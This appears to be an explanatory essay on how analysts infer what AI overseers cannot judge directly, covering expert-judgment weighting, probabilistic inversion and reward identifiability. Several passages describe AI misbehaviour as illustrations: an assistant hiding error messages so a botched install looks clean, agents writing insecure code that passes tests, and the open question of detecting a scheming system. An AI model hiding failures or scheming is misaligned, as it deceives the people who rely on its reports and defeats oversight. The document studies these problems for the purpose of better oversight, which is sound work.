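# Inferring what overseers cannot judge from what they can

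## What overseers can and cannot judge

AI developers use the judgments of overseers, who may be people or models standing in for people, to evaluate their systems or train them further. An overseer might read an answer, run a program or pick the better of two outputs. Much of what developers want to know is beyond what overseers can judge. An overseer can usually tell whether a short answer is good, but may have no idea whether a long proof is right, what a system is aiming at, or how likely it is to cause a rare disaster. Analysts can sometimes infer these harder things from judgments of easier ones. Two bodies of theory bear on when this is possible: probabilistic inversion, from engineering risk analysis, and reward identifiability, from machine learning.

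A reviewer might test a document importer written by an AI agent on a few archives, see the files appear where they should and find the code tidy, yet miss that a specially crafted archive can make the program write outside its own directory. The example comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often agents write code that works but is insecure. Wu and colleagues turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks that described only what each program should do. They then ran two hidden sets of tests on the results, one that checked function and one that replayed an attack. Six leading agents wrote working code on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the tasks. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack on 25.1 per cent. So at most about a third of each agent's working programs were secure.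 The proportion may well be higher for everyday code, because the tasks were built around places where real software had failed and favoured hard cases. Still, a reviewer can infer rather little about whether such a program is secure from the fact that it works.

Overseers can miss serious flaws even when they read code carefully. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of failures in agent-written code, includes ten cases in which the agent had written a password or signing key directly into the program. The login logic around the secret was often correct, which makes the flaw easy to overlook. A model acting as overseer can have blind spots too. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), Amro and Alalfi gave an automated reviewer code with known vulnerabilities and found that it frequently missed serious ones while commenting on style and typing errors. That result is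 over a year old, and newer models may do better.

### Three barriers

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) give three reasons against showing the overseer everything the system did and asking how good it was.

The overseer may not see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages where nobody will read them. The user sees the same error-free log whether the assistant left the machine untouched or botched the installation and hid the error message.

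An overseer may see everything and still not understand it. A mathematician can see every line of an attempted proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct. The reviewer of the importer is in the same position, with all the source code on her screen.

Or the overseer may understand perfectly well and be unable to put a number on the value of what happened. Most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Hardly anyone can say that one is worth 7.3 and the other 6.1, and mean the same thing by those numbers the next day. The usual remedy is to ask for choices instead of scores. (Lang and Forré mostly set this difficulty aside: their main theory assumes that the overseer can state a score, and they treat choices in an appendix.)

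The barriers overlap in practice. In a 2017 simulation, evaluators watched a video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. One could blame either the camera or the evaluators' interpretation of the video. Lang and Forré emphasize that the approval was still informative. An analyst who knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute their approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did. Lang and Forré prove that, under certain conditions, accounting for an overseer's beliefs in this way recovers what the overseer values.

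### Reasoning back from a judgment

Four terms describe the structure these problems share. The *target quantity* is what the analyst wants to know and the overseer cannot judge directly. The *judged quantity* is what the overseer can judge. The *link model* is the analyst's necessary assumption about what judgments each possible value of the target would produce. The *compatible set* contains every value of the target that would have produced the judgments the overseer gave.

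One line of arithmetic is enough to show all four. Suppose there are two unknown numbers, a and b, and the overseer can judge only the difference between them:

a − b = 3

The target is the pair (a, b), the judged quantity is the difference a − b, and the link model is subtraction. The difference is known to be exactly 3, so the compatible set contains every pair with that difference, including (3, 0), (10, 7) and (−1, −4). Repeating the question would not narrow this set, but a different question might. If the overseer can also judge that a + b = 13, then a is 8 and b is 5. A target is *identifiable* when unlimited judgments would shrink the compatible set to a single member, and *partially identifiable* when they would rule out some values but leave several. Whether partial identification is a problem depends on what the answer is for, since the difference alone is enough for someone who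 only needs to know which number is larger.

Lang and Forré construct a case about code with the same structure. An evaluator scores blocks of code by four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Each feature has a weight, which measures how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. To get a block's score, each weight is multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present, and the results are added up. The goal is to infer the weights from the scores. The evaluator scores four blocks, one of which contains a vulnerability that she misses. She believes none of the four has a vulnerability, so the weight on vulnerability is multiplied by zero every time. Her scores determine the other three weights, but the weight on vulnerability could be anything, so some scoring rules that fit her scores reward insecure code.

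The repair is to add a fifth block, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does spot. She sees this block as valid but vulnerable, whereas she saw the earlier one, whose flaw she missed, as simply valid. Subtracting the earlier block's score from the new one's leaves the weight on vulnerability. Her mistake about the earlier block does not distort this result, but the method is demanding because the analyst has to know what she believed about each block.

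### Rewards, behaviour and comparisons

In much of the work on AI the target is a reward function, and this brings in some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying to collect reward. The installation assistant will do as an example. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as "driver missing" or "driver installed". A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each state: "if the driver is missing, run the installer" is part of one. A *reward function* R gives each state, or each step from one state to the next, a number saying how good it is. Let us say 0 while the driver is missing and 10 when it is installed. The *return* G is the total reward of a whole course of events, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

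G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If γ is 0.9 and the driver is missing in the first two states but installed in the third, where the run ends, the return is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1.

People can write down the reward function for an installer but not for "be a helpful assistant", so developers try to infer the latter from what people do or say.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Suppose an analyst sees that an administrator always makes a backup before an update, and concludes that the administrator cares about not losing data. That may be right, but a reward for making backups, regardless of their purpose, would explain the behaviour just as well. Ng and Russell (2000) recognised this problem from the start in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They call it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions may make the same observed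 policy optimal.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's stated preferences. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People typically answered in three to five seconds. One neural network learned a reward function to predict the answers, and another learned to act to score well on it. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that task by hand.

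To get from choices to rewards they needed a link model, and the one they used, with small variations, is still the standard assumption in the theory. It is the *logistic* or *Boltzmann* choice model, and it makes the chance of preferring one option rise with the difference in return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

β measures how sensitive the overseer's choices are to differences in return. When β is 1, the overseer has a 50 per cent chance of choosing A if the returns are equal, 73 per cent if A's return is higher by 1, and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

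The analyst can also apply the rule in reverse. If an overseer prefers A to B 88 per cent of the time, and β is 1, then A's return must be higher by about 2. This gives the analyst only the difference between the returns, as with a and b above, because adding 100 to both leaves every choice probability the same. When the analyst cannot use the overseer's feedback to distinguish two return functions, the difference between them is called *ambiguity*.

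The accuracy of the figure of 2 depends on the rule that produced it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because human raters make mistakes even when one clip is far better. With that assumption, the same 88 per cent implies a difference of about 2.5. Lang and colleagues say that the Boltzmann assumption is false in practice, but they use it because they think real overseers are likely to cause at least as many problems as idealised ones.

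### The question each tradition asks

Probabilistic inversion grew out of cases in which engineers needed numbers that no expert could sensibly give them. *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics* (Kraan, 2002) uses a model of how a plume of released material spreads downwind, in which the plume's width is A times the distance raised to the power B. Neither A nor B has an obvious physical meaning (even the units of A depend on the value of B), so it would be odd to ask an expert how uncertain she is about them. She can, however, say how uncertain she is about the plume's width one kilometre from the source. Kraan considers a question proper if some physical procedure, even an impractical one, could determine the answer. Kraan calls A and B target variables and the widths elicitation variables, the usual term for judged quantities in the literature on expert judgment.

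The expert's answer is a probability distribution over widths, but the analyst wants one over A and B. The analyst therefore looks for a distribution over the target that reproduces the judged distributions when passed through the link model. If T is the link model and ν the judged distribution, this is a distribution μ such that μ(T⁻¹(S)) = ν(S) for every set S of possible judgments. There may be no such distribution, or there may be many. Kraan's example of a case with many is also a model that subtracts one number from another. Kraan and Bedford (2005), in *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, choose among them by a principle of minimum information. The analyst starts from a *background distribution* over the target and reweights it to fit the judgments while departing from it as little as possible, as measured by *relative information*,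 also called Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Identifiability theory instead concerns whether any amount of judgment could determine the target. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) assumes unlimited data of some kind, such as demonstrations or comparisons, and works out which reward functions would have generated exactly the same data. These functions form the compatible set. The paper then examines whether they differ in any way that matters for the intended use, for instance by leading to different policies.

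The subtraction example shows how much these approaches differ. Suppose a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the background distribution treats all pairs as equally likely, and the overseer is certain that a − b = 3. Eight pairs fit. Probabilistic inversion gives each a probability of one eighth, so b averages 3.5. Identifiability theory gives only the list of eight pairs. If the numbers instead run from 0 to 100, with all pairs still equally likely, b averages 48.5. The overseer's judgment has not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the background distribution. This dependence seems to me the main hazard of probabilistic inversion if one forgets where the average came from.

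 Anyone who reads off the average of b without the background distribution beside it will take an assumption for a finding.

Identifiability theory avoids that problem but has its own limits. Its results hold for infinite data, while sets of human judgments are finite and often small. They also take the link model as given. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so learning algorithms often assume a false model of how their data was produced. This mismatch is called *misspecification*, and probabilistic inversion is equally vulnerable to it.

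The analyst first chooses questions that the overseer can answer and that bear on the target. To score the overseer's reliability, the analyst may mix in some *seed questions*, to which the analyst knows the answer and the overseer does not. The analyst then works backward from the answers to the target, finds out what the answers leave undetermined, and decides what to do about it. After allowing for the possibility that the link model is wrong, the analyst tests the whole procedure on cases where someone already knows the truth.

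## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

Structured expert judgment is a set of methods that engineers use when they lack measurements. It has a strict rule, Kraan's test, under which a question is proper only if some physical procedure could determine the answer. The test allows questions about the width of a plume but not about the coefficients A and B.

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe a study that supports the rule. It concerned models of how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and animals. The institutes that had built the models could not supply a single expert able to say how uncertain the models' transfer coefficients were, but experts could say how uncertain they were about the quantities that the models predict.

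A question about a measurable quantity also lets each expert use her own model. An expert who distrusts the plume equation can still say how wide she expects a plume to be, but she couldn't answer a question about the equation's exponent B without first accepting the equation. Kraan calls this approach model-independent elicitation. Experts with rival models answer the same question, so the analyst can compare their answers, and their disagreement about models widens the combined distribution. The distribution the analyst later derives for A and B therefore includes doubts about the equation as well as its coefficients.

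The same test helps with questions about AI. "How safe is this coding agent?" fails, because no measurement would settle it until people agreed what "safe" meant. A question that passes is "In how many of 1,000 runs on these tasks will the agent delete a file outside its working folder?" Goossens and Cooke add in *Expert judgement* that the analyst must state the conditions (here, the tasks and the agent's permissions), because otherwise experts will assume different ones. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, similarly recommends asking about the target itself if experts know a procedure for measuring it, and finding a measurable stand-in if they don't.

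Cooke and Goossens reserve expert judgment for quantities that can be measured in principle but not in practice, and for which related measurements exist. Nobody consults experts about the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or about the wishes of a god, because there are no experts on the subject. A lethal dose for humans does qualify, since toxicologists will not poison people to find it but have data on other species. Related measurements like these can also be used to score the experts.

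### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, scores experts on seed questions and turns the scores into weights. Its name refers to classical hypothesis testing.

For each quantity, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the numbers she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions over many questions.

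Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, predict how many of 100 runs an agent will fail on each of ten tasks. The analyst has already run the agent but has not shown them the results, so these are seed questions. One true value falls in Ana's lowest interval, four in each of her middle intervals and one in her highest. Ben's counts are three, two, two and three, so six of the ten true values fall outside the range to which he gave 90 per cent probability.

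The calibration score measures how surprising these counts would be if the expert's probabilities were right. The analyst first computes the relative information of the observed shares s with respect to the stated probabilities p:

I(s | p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For Ana this is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. The analyst multiplies it by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.89, and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If Ana's probabilities are right, the chance of a result at least this large is 0.83, and that is her calibration score. For Ben the relative information is 0.75, the multiplied figure 15.0 and the score 0.002. (Ana could not have done better. A perfect match would need half a true value in the lowest interval, so 0.83 is the highest score that ten questions allow. With so few questions the chi-square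 distribution is also only a rough approximation.)

An expert can be well calibrated and still tell the analyst very little, so a second score, for information, measures how concentrated her distribution is compared with a background distribution that the analyst chooses. The background is often flat over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. Suppose it is flat from 0 to 100. If Ana's quantiles are 20, 50 and 80, she scores 0.23. If Ben's are 40, 50 and 60, he scores 1.15, and he could score even higher by moving his quantiles closer together, whether or not he was right.

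An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If the other nine tasks resemble this one, Ana's weight is 0.83 × 0.23, or 0.19, and Ben's is 0.002 × 1.15, or about 0.002. Ana gets about 99 per cent of the total weight, although Ben's information score is five times hers. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, and information to matter mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

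Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. Cooke needs the cut-off to prove that, over many questions, an expert can maximise her expected weight only by stating her true beliefs. The proof does not determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst picks the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens rejected the simpler method of searching directly for the best-scoring weights because they found that such weights often bore little relation to how well each expert had done. They also wanted to discourage experts from tilting their answers to get a particular result.

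Goossens and Cooke consider ten seed questions enough, provided that they closely resemble the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because people's performance on them does not predict their performance in their own field. Even questions from the right field can fail. The seeds for a panel on space debris were the numbers of particles that had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers fluctuated. In a study of Dutch dikes, the seeds concerned errors in predicting water levels about two metres above the baseline, while the questions of interest concerned levels above 3.5 metres. That choice is easier to defend because very high water is rare, but good performance on the two-metre questions is only indirect evidence of good performance on those above 3.5 metres.

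### Do performance weights help?

Cooke and Goossens collected the results of 45 panels, with more than 67,000 individual judgments. In 27 panels the performance-weighted combination had a higher overall score (calibration times information) than both the equal-weighted combination and the best single expert. In 15 it gave all the weight to the best expert, so their scores were the same. The equal-weighted combination scored highest in one panel, and the best expert scored highest in two.

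These figures overstate how well performance weights work, because analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge this. Cross-validation is a fairer test because the analyst sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combination on the rest. Three groups wrote their own programs to do this, and much of the dispute is about whether the programs were correct.

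Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, objects that Lin and Cheng's figures do not match the Delft database even before they hold any questions back. For the space-debris panel, Lin and Cheng gave performance weights a score of 0.000006 and equal weights 0.13, whereas Cooke and Goossens gave them 0.25 and 0.14. Cooke suspects that old software or dropped questions explain some of the mismatches, and he cannot explain the rest. He also reports errors in a program by Flandoli and colleagues but trusts one by Eggstaff and colleagues, who had checked it against the standard software.

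Cooke's own comparison of the last two programs, which covers two panels, does not clearly favour his method. With the checked program, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on one panel (0.072 against 0.046) and lower on the other, about the volcano Vesuvius (0.231 against 0.380). The program that Cooke faults put performance weights ahead on both. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on both panels with either program. Performance weights gained from giving narrower distributions, but that does not justify worse calibration when someone is estimating the chance of a disaster. Two panels are hardly enough to settle the matter.

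Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) later tested point forecasts, using the median of the combined distribution as the prediction. They found that performance weighting improved these forecasts by 43 per cent and equal weighting by 29 per cent. This is evidence for performance weights, but a distribution can have an accurate median and still be much too narrow.

The case for asking seed questions is stronger than the case for any particular weights. In a panel on radioactive material in soil, all four experts did badly, and both combinations had a calibration score of about 0.0001. Nobody would have known this without the 31 seed questions. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the combination is acceptably calibrated, and checking that requires seed questions.

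### Ruling answers out

Sometimes an overseer cannot answer a question but can rule out one of the possible answers. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it is not heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments, which they call complementary labels.

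In their procedure, each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the analyst picks a specialist at random and asks whether her option is the answer. If she says yes, the analyst has an ordinary label. If she says no, she has ruled out a wrong option, and because the analyst picked her at random, that option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

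Let A be the system's accuracy, and consider the questions on which the specialist said no. When the system is right, its answer is never the excluded one. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and there is a chance of 1/(K − 1) that the specialist excluded that very option. The rate r at which the system's answer is the excluded one is therefore

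r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

With four options and a rate r of 0.1, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 0.7. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the rate at which the system avoids the excluded option. Since q is 1 − r, the two formulas are equivalent, and 3 × 0.9 − 2 also gives 0.7. Under this link model, accuracy can be determined from r even if nobody can tell which of the system's answers were right.

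The method needs more labels, because an exclusion carries less information than a correct answer. Yin and colleagues calculate that, with K options and an accuracy of A, 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions are worth one ordinary label. That is almost four exclusions with four options and an accuracy of 0.7, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2.

Choosing the specialist at random matters a great deal. Suppose specialists could decide which option to exclude and always excluded the most obviously wrong one, which the system picks in only a tenth of its errors. A system with an accuracy of 0.7 would then give the excluded answer 3 per cent of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 0.91.

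Yin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, using questions with known answers. With 300 exclusions per run, its estimated accuracy on medical exam questions averaged 92.7 per cent, the same as its accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with more options per question, the estimates averaged 77 per cent against a true accuracy of 78, but they had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the three runs. Using many more exclusions together with some ordinary labels reduced that to 1.6 points. The hardest task was sorting 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 19 per cent. Exclusions gave 11 per cent, but with a standard error of about 16 points, which makes that estimate nearly useless.

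They also used exclusions to improve AI systems. Two programs that automatically search for better agent designs used exclusions to choose among candidates, and found designs that beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. Yin and colleagues tried two versions of the signal and reported whichever did better, so the gain is probably a little overstated.

Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the answer keys, without any specialists taking part. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often a real specialist would wrongly exclude the right answer, or how to handle cases on the border between two fields. The method also requires a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a large service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether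 the fault is in theirs.

### Splitting a question into parts

A more common plan is to break a hard question into easier ones, have people judge those, and combine the judgments. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will work for one of the most important questions about a new AI system, which is whether it is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

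Some of the parts will still need contested judgment. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a different model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about the new system. If they get it wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment is in doubt. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that holds.

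Even good judgments of the parts can add up to a bad judgment of the whole if their errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, each with evidence that a new system is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 30 per cent chance of being misleading. If the papers' errors are independent, all ten will mislead about six times in a million. But if the shared theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and every paper would mislead if it were, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5 per cent. Errors may also be correlated because the AI systems that write such papers share training data, or because the people who review the papers share biases. An analyst could rely on fewer papers, but someone would then have to judge which ones matter most.

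Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment. The Delft panels, however, contain real examples of shared error. In a panel on how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the median of the equal-weighted combination. Most of the experts had erred in the same direction, so averaging could not cancel the error. Cooke and Goossens think dependence may be the biggest unsolved problem in their field.

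### Judges who defer to the system

Overseers may also share an error because they got it from the system they are judging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave each four hard questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, then questioned a language model, GPT-3.5, and could change their answers. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

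People were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it. They were also poor at catching its mistakes, ending up with the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where its initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation.

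Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards its initial answer than the others did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The probabilities they gave were less accurate. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong. Both studies used older models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may well be harder to spot.

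Seed questions can expose deference if the analyst includes enough that the system gets wrong and scores those separately. A judge who always agrees with a system that is right 75 per cent of the time will miss every question the system gets wrong, but she will still get 75 per cent of ordinary seed questions right and score higher than the average participant in the first study.

Deference would distort the exclusion method as well. Suppose a system has an accuracy of 0.7 on questions with four options, and specialists who can see its answers accept the wrong ones half the time when the analyst asks about them. The system then seems to give excluded answers less often than it would without deference, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 0.84. The analyst can easily prevent this by hiding the system's answers from the specialists. A cardiologist, for example, can say whether a patient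 has heart disease without knowing the system's diagnosis.

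## Probabilistic inversion, from judged quantities to the target

In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commission of the European Communities began a joint study of MACCS and COSYMA, two computer programs that estimate the risks from accidents at nuclear installations. They wanted a probability distribution for every uncertain input. The study eventually had eight expert panels, according to *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty*, a paper about its results. For the first stage, on how radioactive material spreads through the air and settles, the two commissions chose 16 experts from nine countries and asked them only about quantities that an experiment could measure. Many of the programs' inputs could not be measured, so the analysts developed probabilistic inversion to work back to them from the experts' answers.

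### The plume problem

Kraan, who worked on the study, uses one of its problems as a running example. In the plume equation, the width equals A times the distance raised to the power B. Eight experts gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the width at five distances in one class of weather. These are their combined answers, in metres:

| Distance from source | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
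| 500 m | 33 | 95 | 195 |
| 1 km | 65 | 172 | 346 |
| 3 km | 175 | 446 | 1,040 |
| 10 km | 448 | 1,220 | 3,370 |
| 30 km | 1,100 | 2,820 | 8,250 |

Kraan and the NRC both say the analysts weighted the experts equally, but *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion* (Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, 2006) describes the same figures as performance-weighted.

An answer about one distance would not determine A and B separately. The plume is about 172 metres wide at one kilometre if A is 1 and B is 0.745, and also if A is 0.1 and B is 1.079. At 30 kilometres, however, the first pair gives a width of about 2,200 metres and the second about 6,800. Both widths are within the experts' 90 per cent range, so the answers about 30 kilometres don't rule out either pair, but they do affect how probable each pair is.

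### When a solution exists

The analyst starts with a background distribution λ over the possible values of the target, here pairs of A and B. The link model T turns each pair into the quantities that the experts judged, here five widths. Passing λ through T gives γ, the distribution over widths that the analyst would have predicted without asking anyone. The experts supply a different distribution, ν. The analyst then needs a distribution μ over pairs that satisfies the earlier condition, μ(T⁻¹(S)) = ν(S) for every set S of possible widths. Running T on pairs drawn from such a μ reproduces the experts' distribution.

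Kraan's subtraction example has many solutions. If the expert is certain that the difference is zero, any distribution over pairs of equal numbers is a solution, whether it puts all its weight on (0, 0) or spreads it over millions of pairs.

The inversion may also have no solution. Suppose the model takes one number x and returns two outputs, x and ½, while the expert spreads her probability evenly over the square of pairs with both values between 0 and 1. The model's outputs all lie on a line across the square, and she gives that line a probability of zero, so no distribution over x can reproduce her judgment. The analyst needs to use a different model or find out why the expert disagrees with this one.

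Sometimes the background is at fault. In a third example, the model returns two numbers unchanged and the expert is certain that they are equal. There are solutions, but an analyst who starts with a background spread evenly over the square cannot reach them by reweighting, because that background gives the diagonal a probability of zero and no multiplier can make zero positive. Kraan therefore requires that the experts give no probability to any set of judgments that has zero probability under γ. (The proof also needs some technical conditions, such as a finite relative information between ν and γ.)

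### The solution closest to the background

Under these conditions, Kraan proves that exactly one solution has the smallest relative information with respect to the background. To construct it, the analyst multiplies the background probability of each pair x by g(T(x)), where g(y) is the ratio of the probability density of judgment y under ν to its density under γ. If the experts consider some set of widths twice as likely as the background implied, every pair that produces those widths becomes twice as likely.

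The proof splits the relative information of any solution μ into two parts:

I(μ | λ) = I(ν | γ) + the average over y of I(μ_y | λ_y)

Here μ_y and λ_y are the distributions within the compatible set for judgment y, the set of pairs that would produce y. The average uses the experts' distribution ν. The first part depends only on the experts and the background, so it is the same for every solution. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only if the proportions within the compatible sets match those in the background. The closest solution therefore leaves those proportions unchanged.

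Suppose an analyst considers only three pairs of A and B, with background probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The first two are the pairs above that give a width of 172 metres at one kilometre, and the third gives 300 metres. The experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that the width is 172 metres. The closest solution doubles the first two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2 and reduces the third to 0.2, which gives a relative information of 0.33. Splitting the 80 per cent equally between the first two pairs would also match the experts' judgement, but its relative information is 0.45. The closest solution keeps the first pair three times as likely as the second only because the background probabilities had that ratio, so a decision that depends on which of the two is right would depend on the background.

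In *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, Kraan and Bedford say a second reason to minimise relative information is that it keeps the algorithms numerically stable.

To apply the theorem directly, the analyst would need the joint distribution of everything the experts judged. But the plume experts judged each distance separately and gave only three quantiles for each. This gives the analyst 15 requirements, such as a 5 per cent chance that the width at one kilometre is below 65 metres. Of the distributions that meet them all, the analyst must find the one closest to the background.

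### Reweighting a sample

One way to do this is iterative proportional fitting. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, trace it to survey statistics, where researchers use it to reweight a sample that has too many people from some groups and too few from others, until it matches the census. Du and colleagues apply it to model parameters as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of parameter values from the background distribution and give each the same weight.
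2. Run the model once on each sample and record which interval each output falls into (below the experts' 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50% quantiles, and so on).
3. Take the first judged quantity. For each of its intervals, add up the weights of the samples in it. Multiply each of those weights by the required probability of the interval divided by this total.
4. Do the same for each of the other judged quantities in turn. Each adjustment fits one quantity exactly but may spoil the fit to the others.
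5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights stop changing.

The analyst only needs to run the model and never has to solve it for its parameters, which may be difficult or impossible. Two samples that fall in the same interval for every output get the same multiplier at every step, so their relative weights stay as they were in the background distribution.

Suppose two judged outputs can each be low or high, and four samples cover the four combinations. Each sample starts with a weight of 0.25. The experts think the first output has a 0.8 chance of being high and the second a 0.6 chance.

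| | Low, low | Low, high | High, low | High, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After fitting the first output | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After fitting the second output | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The two samples with a high first output start with a total weight of 0.5. That total must be 0.8, so the analyst multiplies their weights by 1.6 and the other two samples' weights by 0.4. The samples with a high second output then have a total weight of 0.5, which must be 0.6, so the analyst multiplies their weights by 1.2 and the others by 0.8. The first output still has a 0.8 chance of being high, since 0.32 + 0.48 is 0.8, so the procedure stops.

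The two outputs are independent in this solution, but the experts never said they were. Weights of 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 would also meet both requirements, and would make the second output high only when the first is high. The independence comes from the equal starting weights. The fitted weights have a relative information of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the alternative.

Models with related outputs usually need more cycles. Du and colleagues fitted the plume equation to the judgments for 500 metres and one kilometre. They drew 10,000 pairs, with A spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 and B between 0.5 and 1.3. The initial match was poor, as about 45 per cent of the pairs gave plumes wider than the experts' 95% quantile at both distances. After 200 cycles the weighted sample had the required quantiles. A and B had been independent in the background but were now strongly negatively correlated, because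 a large A gives a plausible width only with a small B.

### The recovered distribution of A and B

Kraan used all five distances and a program called PREJUDICE, which uses convex optimisation, instead of cycling through the judged quantities, to find the weights that minimise relative information. The results depended on the analyst's choice of background distribution and set of samples.

| | 900 samples, A uniform | 900 samples, A log-uniform | 62,280 samples, A log-uniform |
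|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5% quantile | 0.022 | 0.0099 | 0.0027 |
| A, median | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| A, 95% quantile | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| B, 5% quantile | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| B, median | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B, 95% quantile | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Rank correlation of A and B | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.91 |

The first two columns use the same samples and differ only in the background for A. Under a uniform background, equal intervals of A are equally likely. Under a log-uniform one, equal ratios are equally likely, so A is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Switching from uniform to log-uniform more than halves the median of A. Both versions reproduce the experts' quantiles for the widths, so the experts' answers give no reason to prefer either. Kraan chose the log-uniform background because the plausible values of A covered several orders of magnitude.

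The NRC's analysts checked their results by drawing samples from the recovered distributions and running them through the model. They found that the output closely matched the experts' answers. This is a good test of the arithmetic, but two rather different distributions of A can pass it.

The choice of samples matters because an analyst can only reweight samples that exist. To choose the first 900, Kraan took various combinations of the experts' quantiles, such as a narrow plume at 500 metres and a wide one at 30 kilometres, found the A and B that came closest to each, and sampled around those points. Five runs with different random combinations gave 5% quantiles of A between 0.0011 and 0.0197. Kraan then wrote a version of PREJUDICE that adds samples where they are most needed. At each step, it finds the combination of intervals where a sample would get the largest multiplier and searches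 for parameter values that produce it. Five runs of this version gave 5% quantiles of A between 0.0024 and 0.0030.

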